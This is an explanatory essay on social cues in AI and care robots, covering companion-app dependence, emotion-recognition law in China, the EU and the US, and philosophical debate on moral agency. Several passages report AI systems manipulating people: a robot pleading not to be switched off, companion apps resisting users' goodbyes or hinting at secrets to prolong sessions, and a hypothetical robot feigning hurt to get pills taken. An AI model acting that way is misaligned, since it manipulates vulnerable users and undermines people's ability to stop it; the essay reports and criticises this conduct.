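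The robot begged 43 participants not to switch it off and said it was scared of the dark. Thirteen of them left it on, compared with one of the 42 participants whose robot stayed silent. Some said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, or afraid of doing something wrong. Those who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it had stayed silent.

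The robot's earlier friendliness had no reliable effect on whether people switched it off. People hesitated longest, at 14.4 seconds, when a robot that had been businesslike pleaded with them. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the plea clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot. A single well-timed cue can therefore influence people without rapport.

Most people still switched the robot off, and those who left it on lost nothing. The stakes are higher in a care home. In the earlier example of a lift, the robot's arms reached the resident in four seconds, so if someone hesitates for an extra five seconds before pressing the stop button, the robot could touch her against her wishes. A care robot should never plead for itself when someone tries to stop it. It should still warn them if switching it off would let a resident fall, because that warning is true and protects the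 resident.

### Dependence and comfort

Most of these experiments examined one conversation, but people may use a companion app every day for years. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that the harm often develops over the course of a relationship, not in any one message. A kind sentence that comforts one person can make another more dependent and strengthen a third person's delusion. They borrow the term "pathogenic vulnerability" from moral philosophy for cases in which an attempt to help leaves someone more vulnerable. For example, an app might relieve a widower's loneliness so well that he stops answering his friends' calls, and a test that scored each message separately would not detect the harm.

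The gravest cases have reached the courts. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to one of its chatbots. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over their son's suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. These cases show how severe the harm can be, but not how often chatbots cause or prevent harm.

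Some people report large benefits. Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so it is unclear how these students would have fared without the app. De Freitas, who led the study of goodbyes, has also found that talking to an AI companion can reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard.

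Machine-written sympathy can be very convincing. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht asked 556 people to judge replies to other people's accounts of personal experiences. The participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew who had written each one. Yin, Jia and Wakslak studied the recipients of such replies in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024). AI replies made recipients feel more heard than human replies did, but recipients felt less heard when they believed an AI had written the reply.

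*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports the same drop in nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. People rated AI-written replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them, especially if the replies expressed shared feeling or care. They may value the thought that somebody chose to spend time on them, which a machine can't provide.

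These results and Cheng and colleagues' experiment on labels pose a problem for designers. Telling people they are talking to a machine reduces the comfort they get from it but may not reduce its influence on their judgment. A label is still worth having because people are entitled to know, but it is not a sufficient safeguard.

### Whether displays of care deceive people

Philosophers have argued about such displays since well before chatbots became convincing, and most assume the machines feel nothing. Whether a machine would need feelings to be a moral agent is a separate question.

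Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued in *In the hands of machines?* (2006) that people want to be loved and cared for, not merely to believe that they are. A care home resident who takes comfort in the thought that a robot cares about her is mistaken. They also expected care homes to use robots to save on staff, which would reduce the little human contact residents have.

A defender of care robots can answer that comfort doesn't have to depend on a false belief. A resident may enjoy the robot's greeting as she enjoys a film, knowing that the characters aren't real, and at three in the morning she may otherwise have no company. This is a good answer for residents who understand what the robot is, but it fails for a resident with dementia who believes that the robot loves her. It also doesn't address staffing, since a manager can cut the night shift whatever the residents believe.

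Sherry Turkle of MIT watched older people confide in Paro, a robot seal. In *Alone Together* (2011), she feared that people would get used to companionship without the demands of friendship. Real friends, who get tired, disagree and need help, might then seem like too much trouble. The best reply is that many lonely people have no friends to displace, and some may gain confidence from practising with a machine. Cheng and colleagues give Turkle some support, because they found that a single affirming conversation left people less willing to mend a quarrel. But the study measured intentions and did not follow participants to see whether their friendships suffered.

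Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey listed deception and infantilisation among the risks of robot care in *Granny and the robots* (2012). In later work, they argued that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intends it to, and that what makes this wrong is the harm that follows. For example, someone who overestimates how much a robot understands may trust it with decisions it makes badly. On this view, harmless displays seem acceptable, and designers could prevent much of the harm by making the robot's limits obvious. But it is hard to know which displays are harmless. If Xu and colleagues are right about relationships, a display that does no harm in a demonstration may do harm after a year.

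In *Are Emotional Robots Deceptive?* (2012), Mark Coeckelbergh questioned the standard that critics apply to robots, pointing out that people's own emotional displays are not always sincere. An exhausted nurse may smile at a resident without feeling cheerful, and the resident will mostly care whether the smile suits the occasion. Demanding real emotion from a robot would hold it to a higher standard than people meet. Critics can reply that what the resident tells the nurse may still move her, and she may act on it the next day, so her smile is fair evidence of how she will behave, while a robot's smile may be evidence only of its programming.

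John Danaher distinguished three kinds of robot deception in *Robot Betrayal* (2020). A robot may misrepresent the outside world, for instance by telling a resident that her daughter has phoned when she hasn't. It may seem to have a feeling or ability that it lacks. Or it may hide an ability that it has, for example by turning its eyes away from a resident who is undressing while another camera keeps recording. Danaher considers hiding an ability the most serious kind because it can amount to betrayal. He doubts that seeming to have a feeling is deception, since behaviour is the only evidence anyone has of what others feel, and a robot that consistently behaves as if it cares gives the same evidence.

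This argument requires consistent behaviour, and a companion app that resists a goodbye fails that condition. "I need you" suggests an attachment, and someone attached to the user would also care whether she got enough sleep. If the message is meant to lengthen sessions, the display of feeling hides a commercial purpose. Danaher could therefore object to it as firmly as the Sparrows do, although he would accept a display of affection that hid nothing.

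### Tact and manipulation

Considerate people also use cues to influence others. A nurse lowers her voice to calm a frightened resident and waits for a good moment to mention the bath. Such tact differs from manipulation in whose interests it serves and whether the person being influenced would accept it if they knew its purpose. The table applies both tests to four invented cases.

| Cue | Does it serve her interests? | Would she accept it if told? |
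|---|---|---|
| The care robot slows its arms and speaks softly so that a lift is less alarming | Yes | Almost certainly |
| A companion app hints at a secret to keep her chatting | No | Probably not |
| The care robot acts hurt so that she will take her pills | Perhaps | Probably not |
| A chatbot praises how she handled a quarrel, because praise brings users back | No | Perhaps |

A robot can use social skill against a person even when it means to help. Suppose it gets a woman to take her pills by making her feel guilty about a feeling it doesn't have. Taking them may be good for her, but the robot could instead tell her what they are for and accept her answer, which would leave the decision with her.

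Her acceptance is not enough either if she doesn't know what the cue is likely to do to her, as the case of praise shows. Many people like praise and would agree to a "supportive" chatbot. Fewer might agree if they knew that its replies would make them surer they were right and less willing to apologise. A notice that she is talking to an AI doesn't give her that information.

A company may also profit from a cue that is good for the user. Encouragement that keeps a pupil working on fractions helps both her and the firm that sells the tutoring program. Their interests can conflict, for example when the pupil has learned enough for the day and wants to stop, and the program's response at that point can show whose interests come first. Regulators who write duties for companion services could therefore test how those services respond when a user says goodbye.

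Some people can't understand an explanation of the cue. A resident with advanced dementia may mistake a robot seal for a live animal and become calmer when she strokes it. Her family can reasonably accept this on her behalf if she always loved animals and still has visitors. They would have no such reason to accept a seal that cried whenever she put it down.

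## Privacy and the law on reading emotions

Companion apps in China must now identify users who are in crisis, while schools in the European Union may not use software that infers pupils' emotions from their faces or voices. A developer who sells the same chatbot in both places has to obey both rules. A service can meet most requirements to identify users in crisis by paying attention to their words, which the European ban allows because it covers only inferences from people's bodies. The rules do conflict once a system has a camera or a microphone.

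### Duties to notice

Five Chinese agencies adopted the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services on 10 April 2026, and the Measures took effect on 15 July. The Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and learning services are exempt if they involve no such interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

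In China, providers of humanlike AI services must promptly identify safety risks to users while protecting their privacy, according to the full translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). If a service finds that a user's emotions are swinging to extremes, it must calm the user and encourage them to seek help. If the user is clearly about to harm themselves, or is losing a large amount of money, the provider must offer practical help and notify their guardian or emergency contact. The service must ask for a contact at registration, whereas OpenAI's trusted-contact feature is optional.

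When a user shows signs of dependence or addiction, the service must remind them, for instance with a pop-up, that an AI is producing the replies. It must also remind every user of the time after each two hours of continuous use, which requires only a clock. It must end the conversation when a user asks to leave, so the replies meant to keep users from leaving that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps would be illegal.

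The December 2025 draft required more observation than the final text. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes the draft, and the table compares it with the final text.

| Matter | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Assess users' emotions and intervene if they are extreme | Respond on discovering extreme emotions |
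| Dependence | Assess how dependent users are | Warn of the risk, and remind users who show signs of it |
| A user who says he will kill himself | A person takes over the conversation, and the provider alerts his contact | The provider gives help and alerts his contact |
| Training models on conversations | Only with the user's separate consent | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
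| Simulated relatives | Banned for elderly users | Banned for minors, along with simulated partners |

The final text no longer tells providers to assess users' emotions in general, but they still have to detect a crisis to respond to it, and their safety assessments must cover how they identify users in extreme states. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describe the result in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* as a minimum duty to recognise risk and respond. A provider could probably meet this duty by scanning for signs of crisis, without continuously tracking every user's mood. Dropping the human takeover may also protect privacy. Singer and Sheehan cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse.

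Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, object that the Measures give vulnerable users special protection only on the basis of age, so an adult with a serious mental illness gets none. They propose that a service assess a user's mental state before it opens its most immersive features, and again if the user's behaviour changes markedly. To limit the intrusion, they would allow only necessary data, forbid its use for commercial profiling or pricing, and let users contest the result before a human reviewer. These limits are reasonable, but the service would still have to make a sensitive judgment about people who came only for conversation.

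The meaning of "emotional interaction" is also unsettled. Hong Yanqing, who helps to draft Chinese technical standards, proposed during the consultation that a dialogue should count if two of three things are true: the system recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it uses a structured empathetic style. The first two come close to Wallach's definition of sociability, so Hong's test could bring a machine under the rules simply because it is sociable.

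Two American states impose narrower duties. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing a companion chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. The referral duties in both states depend on what the user expresses, so neither law requires a company to study faces.

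The states also differ from China in enforcement. California lets injured users sue, and Singer and Sheehan point out that this leaves companies some freedom to choose their own safeguards. China prescribes more of the safeguards and relies on regulators to check them.

### The European ban

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned the sale or use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education (quoted in Inside Global Tech, 2025). The Act justifies the ban on the grounds that such systems are unreliable and that workers and pupils have much less power than the institutions that would observe them.

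The ban is narrower than its wording suggests, because the European Commission's guidelines limit it to inferences from biometric data. The Act defines this as personal data that results from technical processing of someone's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics". That includes a face or voice but not the meaning of a typed sentence. It probably includes typing rhythm, which is a behavioural characteristic. The table is based on descriptions of the guidelines in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* and by the law firm CMS.

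| What the software does | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Infers from a pupil's face or voice that she is sad | Yes |
| Infers from her essay that she is sad | No, because text is not biometric data |
| Detects a frown or a raised voice and infers nothing from it | No |
| Detects that a pilot is tired or in pain | No, because these are physical states |
| Monitors employees' voices for signs of burnout | Yes, even if the aim is their well-being |
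| Infers from an employee's face that he means to resign | Unclear, because the ban names emotions and not intentions |
| Tracks the emotions of a call centre's customers | No, but other duties apply |

The ban would still apply to a detector that identifies a scowl and passes it to a later program that infers the emotion. The guidelines exempt the detection of expressions only if nobody uses it to infer emotions.

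The exceptions for medical and safety reasons are also narrow. Therapeutic uses need a certified medical device. Safety means protecting life and health, so a shop can't use the safety exception to prevent theft by its staff. There must be an explicit need, the system must do no more than is strictly necessary, and nobody may reuse the data for another purpose.

Elsewhere the Act permits emotion recognition but treats it as high-risk. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires whoever uses such a system to tell the people exposed to it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* confirm this. The law firm Stephenson Harwood gives as examples a wearable device that infers mood and a game that captures a player's expressions.

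The stricter duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on the same day, but an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. The right to know that a machine is reading one's emotions therefore applies 16 months before the Act's main quality requirements for that machine. The amendment did not change the ban on emotion inference. The prohibitions it added, which apply from 2 December 2026, concern sexual images.

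Because the resident is neither a worker nor a pupil, the care robot may read fear from her face, provided someone tells her that it does. But the carer beside her is at work. Under the Commission's guidelines, a system aimed at customers must not track employees, and by the same logic the robot should not read the carer's emotions. It then has to identify which face to ignore. A coloured badge on the carer would make this possible without the additional biometric data that face recognition would collect.

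A company that stays outside the AI Act's ban can still break data protection law. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had breached the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, by using software that analysed emotions in recorded calls. The authority's findings covered customers as well as employees, and it ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions.

Breaking the European ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The largest fine under the Chinese Measures is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, although the authorities can also order a service to stop. Fines alone would therefore lead a company that sells in both markets to risk noticing too little about people's emotions rather than inferring too much.

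### The privacy objection

A care robot can detect a resident's flinch only if its camera is on her when it happens. At 30 frames a second, a camera that follows her for the 16 hours she is awake takes about 1.7 million pictures a day. A flinch that lasts a third of a second appears in ten of them. Most of the others show her eating, dozing or talking to her daughter. Duan and colleagues warn that machines that are always present and sensing, in homes and hospitals, collect data in ways people hardly notice, and that Chinese privacy law offers little practical guidance on this.

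The robot's inferences can be more intrusive than its pictures. A resident may not mind that it sees her face at breakfast, but she may mind a record that she looks sad whenever her son telephones. She has told nobody this, and it may not be true. A nurse might notice the same thing, but she forgets most of what she sees, the resident can tell when she is looking, and no manager can search her memory for every morning the resident looked sad.

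People in care or at work may also be unable to refuse. A resident who objects to the robot may have to wait in bed until a nurse is free, and an employee who objects to a camera may look as if he has something to hide. A signature given under such pressure is weak evidence of consent. The resident's room-mate and visitors have not signed anything. People who know about the software may also learn to keep their faces still, which removes the cues the robot uses.

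Engineers can address part of this by having the robot analyse video on the device and send none of it out. A thief then can't steal the footage from a distant server, and the manufacturer can't train on it. This protects the resident from outsiders, but much less from the care home, which still receives the alerts and may be the observer she worries about most.

Deleting the inferences helps more, but if someone flinches at any touch, the robot needs a record of that to interpret her flinches. Staff also need some record to check why it went ahead with a lift. A compromise would be to keep one figure, such as the share of lifts she wanted in which she flinched, and a short log of each lift, and to delete the pictures and the guesses about her mood the same day.

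Limits on how data may be used address the worry that the home or the manufacturer will use a sign of loneliness to sell the resident something. The Chinese Measures forbid providers to pass users' conversations to third parties without clear consent or another legal basis, and let users delete those conversations. Such limits depend on enforcement, because the resident can't see what happens to the data. They also still allow the machine to observe her, so they don't satisfy someone who doesn't want a machine to study her.

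She needs a way to say no. Consent that she can withdraw works well if a nurse will then lift her without a long wait. It works badly for a resident with advanced dementia, who may not remember that she agreed or know that she can withdraw consent. Her family can decide for her, but the staff should still switch the camera off if it visibly upsets her.

The home could also observe much less. The robot needs to detect reluctance mainly while it is moving her. Six two-minute lifts a day take 12 minutes, or 1.25% of her waking hours. Pressure sensors in the arms could detect her pulling away during lifts without capturing her face, and the handle that stops the arms when she lets go requires no inference. This approach would miss a resident crying by the window in the afternoon, but she could decide in advance whether a machine should watch for distress at such times.

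### A pupil in distress

Suppose a 13-year-old is doing fractions with a tutoring program on a school laptop with a camera and microphone. Her voice shakes when she answers aloud. Then she types that she is stupid and wishes she could disappear.

The AI Act's ban doesn't stop a program in a European school from interpreting a pupil's typed sentence, because the sentence is text. But the program may not infer sadness from her shaking voice unless an exception applies. The school could argue that it is protecting her life. However, using a microphone to listen to every pupil all year in case one is in despair looks much more like the general well-being monitoring that the guidelines rule out than a response to an explicit need.

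It is less clear whether confusion, the state most useful for a tutor to detect, counts as an emotion under the Act. The Act's examples include embarrassment and amusement but not confusion, though the Commission wants "emotion" read broadly. A cautious developer would infer confusion from the pupil's wrong answers, which are probably better evidence.

The answer may change if she uses the program at home. According to CMS, the Commission's examples put emotion detection in an online language course outside the ban, so a program her parents bought might be allowed to detect emotion in her voice if she was told. But the Dutch data protection authority extends the ban to online and distance learning. A school that sets the program as homework should assume the ban still applies.

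In China, an ordinary fractions tutor is exempt as a learning service. If the tutor also has a name and a personality and asks a girl under 14 about her day every evening, it may be providing continuing emotional interaction. The provider would then need her parents' consent because of her age, and would have to watch for signs of crisis and alert her guardian if her life seemed to be in danger. The tutor could not present itself as her older sister. The two American laws would probably not apply to an ordinary tutor either, but would require a companion to refer her to a crisis service if she expressed suicidal thoughts.

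One design could meet all these rules. The program leaves the camera off and uses the microphone only to transcribe her answers. When she types that she wishes she could disappear, it stops the lesson, asks whether she is thinking of hurting herself and shows her a crisis number. It also offers to contact a named adult. If her reply suggests immediate danger, it alerts an adult without waiting for her permission. The program should ask her before alerting anyone because many of these messages will be false alarms.

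This design would miss a pupil who cries silently while typing correct answers. Software that reads faces might detect her distress, but it would also misread many classmates who were tired or bored. The European ban applies to AI systems and not to teachers, so the pupil's best protection is an adult who can see her. A school that left the class unsupervised because it had the program would remove that protection.

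## Whether a moral agent must be sociable

A tutoring program that misses a pupil's silent crying is worse at its job than an attentive teacher. Whether such a machine could be a moral agent is a separate question. On the stronger reading of Wallach's requirement, a machine without sociability could never act for moral reasons or answer for what it did, however well it behaved.

One clear case of a moral agent who lacks sociability would show that moral agents don't have to be sociable. Machines can't provide that case, because people disagree about whether any machine is a moral agent. Philosophers have therefore looked at two groups of people. People with psychopathy often treat others badly even though they read them well. Many autistic people find others hard to read but are very conscientious.

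### Psychopathy and distress cues

In some social animals, a sign of submission stops an attack. The psychologist James Blair proposed in the 1990s that people have a similar mechanism, which curbs aggression when the victim shows distress, and that psychopaths may lack it. He thought children need this mechanism to learn that moral rules differ from conventions. Most young children say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would be wrong whatever the teacher said. Blair predicted that psychopaths would not make this distinction, and his tests supported the prediction. Later results were less clear. When Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave prisoners a list of acts and told them in advance how many were moral wrongs, prisoners with more psychopathic traits sorted the acts about as well as other prisoners did.

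In *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy*, Blair turned the theory into one about learning. The amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, links harmful acts with the unpleasantness of seeing the victim's distress, and this link later steers a healthy person away from such acts. In *Emotion-based learning systems and the development of morality* (2017), he proposed that learning which responses lead to which outcomes plays a similar role.

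A standard model of learning shows how this could work. Suppose a child gets 4 units of pleasure from grabbing toys. Each time another child cries, her aversion to grabbing, *V*, moves 30% of the way towards the distress she feels herself, *d*:

new *V* = *V* + 0.3 (*d* − *V*)

If the crying upsets her a lot (*d* = 10), her aversion rises from 0 to 3 and then to 5.1, so she stops grabbing after the second time. If a child is only a fifth as upset by it (*d* = 2), her aversion never rises above 2 and she keeps grabbing.

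A third child feels the full 10 but notices the crying only every fifth time. If she learns nothing from the occasions she misses, her aversion reaches 5.1 the second time she notices, and she stops grabbing. But if she takes each missed occasion as proof that grabbing is harmless (*d* = 0), her aversion fades between the times she notices and never rises above about 3.6, so she keeps grabbing too.

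The figures are invented, but they illustrate two different problems that can look the same from outside. The second child hardly minds other people's distress, and the third doesn't notice it. An adult could help the third child just by telling her whenever she had made someone cry. A care robot has the same problem as the third child if it frightens someone while lifting them and logs the lift as a success.

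*When psychopathy impairs moral judgments* (Marsh and Cardinale, 2012) provides some evidence linking psychopathy to a weak amygdala response when people judge whether it is acceptable to frighten someone. Failing to notice distress may matter as well. Maretti's *Psychopathy and aggression* describes a 2009 study in which more obvious signs of distress overcame the impairment in children with psychopathic traits.

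Many psychopaths are good at reading people in other respects. The standard checklist describes them as glib and manipulative, and deceiving someone usually requires a fair idea of what they believe. In *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, Bollard (2013) says that psychopaths are adept at working out what others think, citing a study of how well 25 psychopaths and 25 matched controls understood stories.

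Psychopathy is therefore good evidence that social skill isn't enough for moral agency, but much weaker evidence that it is necessary. Even if Blair is right, he has explained only how people come to find harm aversive. An adult who has learned this aversion and then loses her sight and hearing doesn't stop being a moral agent. A machine might acquire the same aversion in some other way.

### Autistic people and moral agency

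Jeanette Kennett (2002), in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency*, compared psychopaths with autistic people. Psychopaths are usually said to be amoral because they lack empathy. But researchers also described autistic people as lacking empathy, and autistic people are not amoral, so Kennett concluded that a lack of empathy can't be what makes psychopaths amoral. She thought the difference was that autistic people have "reverence for reason". They recognise that other people's interests give them reasons to act, even if they can't easily tell what those interests are. She took this to support Kant, who based morality on reason, against David Hume, who based it on sympathy.

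Kennett discussed only people with what was then called high-functioning autism, so her argument does not cover every autistic person. It also depends on the claim that autistic people lack empathy. Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith put the difficulty as four statements that cannot all be true:

1. Empathy is the only source of morality.
2. People who have no empathy should have no morality.
3. Autistic people lack empathy.
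4. Autistic people have a sense of morality.

*Caring and Empathy* (Driver, 2010) explains which of these claims each philosopher rejects. Kennett rejects the first. McGeer (*Varieties of moral agency*, 2008) rejects the first two but keeps Hume's idea that morality rests on feeling. She argues that autistic people may have other feelings that support it, such as a strong desire for order, compassion, and a concern for their place in society and in the universe.

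Michael Slote, who thinks empathy is essential, rejects either the third or the fourth. He suggests that some autistic people do have empathy, and that Kennett's examples show people trying to fit in or please others rather than acting morally. David Shoemaker similarly suggested that autistic people may be trying less to do right than to follow rules they have been taught. A presentation at Autscape, a conference run by autistic people, quoted this view and rejected it.

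Many non-autistic people would also fail the standard that Slote and Shoemaker set. They are honest because their parents taught them to be, or because they want their neighbours to like them. A firm attachment to rules can keep someone honest when everyone around her has started to cheat. *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency* cites much evidence that at least many autistic people have moral understanding and that others rightly hold them accountable.

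The third statement is the weakest. Psychologists now distinguish cognitive empathy, working out what someone thinks or feels, from affective empathy, responding with a fitting emotion. Bollard argues that autistic people mainly have difficulty with cognitive empathy and psychopaths with affective empathy. In one study she describes, parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer while playing with their children. Autistic children were less likely to notice, but those who noticed responded and offered comfort as often as other children did. In another, autistic adults were worse at judging people's feelings from photographs. Once the researchers told them what the people were feeling, they responded as emotionally as everyone else.

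Some autistic people have weaker emotional responses to others, but autism itself may not be the reason. Geoffrey Bird and colleagues (2010) measured participants' brain activity when they knew that someone close to them was in pain. The response was weaker in people with alexithymia, which is trouble identifying one's own emotions, whether or not they were autistic. Alexithymia is more common among autistic people, so researchers who don't measure it can easily attribute its effects to autism.

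These findings undermine Kennett's argument that morality doesn't need feeling, because the autistic people she described may care about others as warmly as anyone. But they strengthen the case against requiring moral agents to be sociable. One of Bollard's examples is Jerry, an autistic 14-year-old who left his family in a Mexican border town and walked ten miles back to their hotel. He didn't realise, as most people would have, that his family would worry, and they searched for him all day. His mistake is no reason to think he didn't care about them or wasn't a moral agent.

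Field (2021), in *Moral Appraisal for Everyone*, argues that the appraisal of neuroatypical people, including whether they deserve blame, should depend on what others can reasonably expect of them, with no special weight on which moral reasons they respond to. By this standard, Jerry's family could not reasonably expect him to guess that they would worry, but once they had explained, they could expect him to leave a note next time.

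Driver holds that a moral agent must care about doing right. She notes that a doctor deciding which of many injured people to treat first has to suppress the urge to share their feelings to avoid being overwhelmed. She adds that moral agents must be able to examine and correct their own emotional reactions, for example when they notice that they are favouring a friend. *Compassionate and Cognitively Diverse* reaches a similar view from Kantian ethics. It treats compassion as a commitment to other people's good, which someone can have without the feelings that usually accompany it.

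Autistic people who find social cues difficult still pick up some of them, understand what people tell them, and can ask questions. Their example shows that a moral agent doesn't need to be fluent with social cues, but not that someone with no way of learning what others feel could still be a moral agent.

### Misunderstanding in both directions

Wallach's definition requires cues that the people involved understand, so someone can be sociable in one group and unsociable in another. In 2012 the autistic sociologist Damian Milton proposed that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other, and called this the double empathy problem. On this view, the difficulty does not come only from something the autistic person lacks.

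Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 by passing a story along chains of eight people. Chains of only autistic people kept as much of the story as chains of only non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 311 people in 2025, the mixed chains did as well as the others, so it is uncertain whether mixed groups communicate worse. But in both experiments, autistic people passed information to one another as well as non-autistic people did, which is evidence against a general inability to communicate.

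Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) uses Milton's idea to answer philosophers who doubt that autistic people are full moral agents. These philosophers reason that people must understand others to know what is good for those others. The most extreme of them, Deborah Barnbaum, excludes autistic people from the moral community. But if failing to understand people unlike oneself removed moral agency, non-autistic people who misread autistic people would lose theirs too.

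The same reasoning counts against making sociability a condition of moral agency. A nurse who moves to a country where she can't read people's faces or manners becomes less sociable there, and probably a worse nurse for a while, but she is still as much a moral agent as she was before she moved.

### Taking part in blame and forgiveness

A different argument begins with what it means to hold someone responsible. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson described the "reactive attitudes", such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which are people's responses to the goodwill or ill will others show them. He contrasted them with the "objective attitude", in which one sees a person as someone to manage, treat or train. He thought holding people responsible consists largely of being prone to the reactive attitudes.

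Gary Watson and Michael McKenna developed the idea that these attitudes communicate something. McKenna compares responsibility to a conversation. For example, a resident resents a carer's contemptuous remark and says so, the carer apologises or explains himself, and she forgives him or doesn't. If being responsible means being able to take part in such an exchange, a responsible agent must be able to recognise resentment and give an answer the other person understands. These abilities are close to Wallach's definition of sociability, so this argument, unlike the evidence from psychopathy, is about agency itself.

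*Conversation, Responsibility, and Autism Spectrum Disorder* objects that McKenna's theory has trouble accounting for autistic agents. Suppose the carer is autistic. He spoke bluntly without meaning any contempt, and he didn't notice the resident's frozen expression. The next day the resident's daughter tells him that he hurt her mother's feelings, and he writes the resident a sincere apology. He has taken part in the exchange without reading or giving any nonverbal cues.

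A defender of Strawson can accept this case and require only moral communication, in any form the people involved can manage. This requirement is more plausible, but it weakens the link between moral agency and sociability. If every written sentence counts as a social cue, being sociable means little more than being able to communicate. If only features such as glances, pauses and tones of voice count, it doesn't follow that a moral agent needs to recognise them.

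Malle and Scheutz report that people readily blame robots that violate norms, both in imagined scenarios and in real interactions. They think blame is useful because it gives the offender reasons not to repeat the violation, so it can regulate a robot only if the robot learns from it. But people also treat computers socially out of habit, so their readiness to blame a robot doesn't show that the robot deserves blame.

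If a care robot lifts a resident against her will, she may well resent it, and the robot can apologise. The home will then probably adjust how readily the robot asks before lifting someone. This treats the robot as something to be managed, which Strawson called taking the objective attitude. If the robot can't be hurt, it has nothing to resent or forgive when someone insults it, so it could take part in resentment and forgiveness only as the offender. Companies are similar in some respects, since customers resent them and accept their apologies, but a company has members who can feel ashamed of what it did.

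### Whether a machine has to feel

Michael LaChat argued in 2003 that a robot capable of moral decisions must have empathy, meaning the ability to feel other people's pain. Malle and Scheutz replied that a robot could act morally by sparing people pain without feeling it. They pointed out that someone who feels another person's pain but acts immorally has still done wrong, and they suspected LaChat had assumed that people who feel others' pain will act to reduce it.

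This is a good answer to the question of whether the robot acts well. Malle and Scheutz claim no more than that, because they distinguish moral competence from moral agency.

In *Moral appearances* (2010), Mark Coeckelbergh worried that a robot that followed rules without emotions would resemble a psychopath, but he doubted that anyone could establish whether a robot really has emotions. He argued that people can't inspect one another's minds either, and that human morality already relies on appearances. He therefore suggested that it might be enough for a robot to appear to have emotions, and he called such robots "quasi-moral".

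Psychopaths are also a problem for Coeckelbergh's proposal. A charming psychopath may display remorse convincingly, but people stop trusting that display when they learn how he behaves elsewhere. Coeckelbergh could reply that conduct over several years is part of how someone appears. That makes appearances a better guide to whether a robot can be trusted, but they are still only evidence of it. Displays of care can also deceive people, so a designer needs a better reason to include them than making the robot seem moral.

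In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (2016), Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues propose giving robots emotions of their own, grounded in their bodies. Their robot would have to keep internal variables, including simulated hormones, in balance, so that some things would be good or bad for the robot itself. It would learn morality much as Blair thinks children do. In their main example, the robot sees one person hit another, who cries out. It should feel anger or compassion, work out who was responsible, reproach the attacker and perhaps step in.

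They describe emotions using four quantities: hope, fear, relief and frustration. Hope and relief count as positive and fear and frustration as negative, so the overall feeling is

valence = hope − fear + relief − frustration

Shame works like fear, as an expectation of blame, and pride works like hope, as an expectation of praise. If a robot bumps a resident's arm and expects her to reproach it, with a shame of 0.8, its valence is −0.8. If no reproach comes, shame gives way to relief, and its valence becomes +0.8. That is reasonable if she isn't hurt. But if she winced and the robot missed it, the robot learns that bumping her is fine. Such a robot depends heavily on recognising social cues, because people's reactions help train it. Balkenius and colleagues show why sociability would matter for robots that learn this way, but they do not show that every moral agent must be sociable.

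DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, comes closest to making sociability a condition of moral agency. She requires a moral agent to have a body, the ability to learn, empathy and an orientation towards the good, but not consciousness. By empathy she means recognising that others have their own needs and beliefs, which requires at least a simple theory of mind. A robot might do this by measuring body language, signs of stress and tone of voice, and it must be able to tell a toddler from a magazine rack. Her argument supports the need to recognise others and what might harm them. But she offers these measurements as one way of doing this, so a machine that learned about people's needs by asking them could also meet her condition.

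Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, thinks all such conditions leave out sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, which she considers essential. She imagines "moral zombies" that behave exactly as people do but feel nothing. If someone asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, the zombie will step off. But it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that it is responding to the person's reason for asking. She argues that for a machine that feels nothing, values can only be items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. She accepts that psychopaths are sentient but not full moral agents, because she holds that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient.

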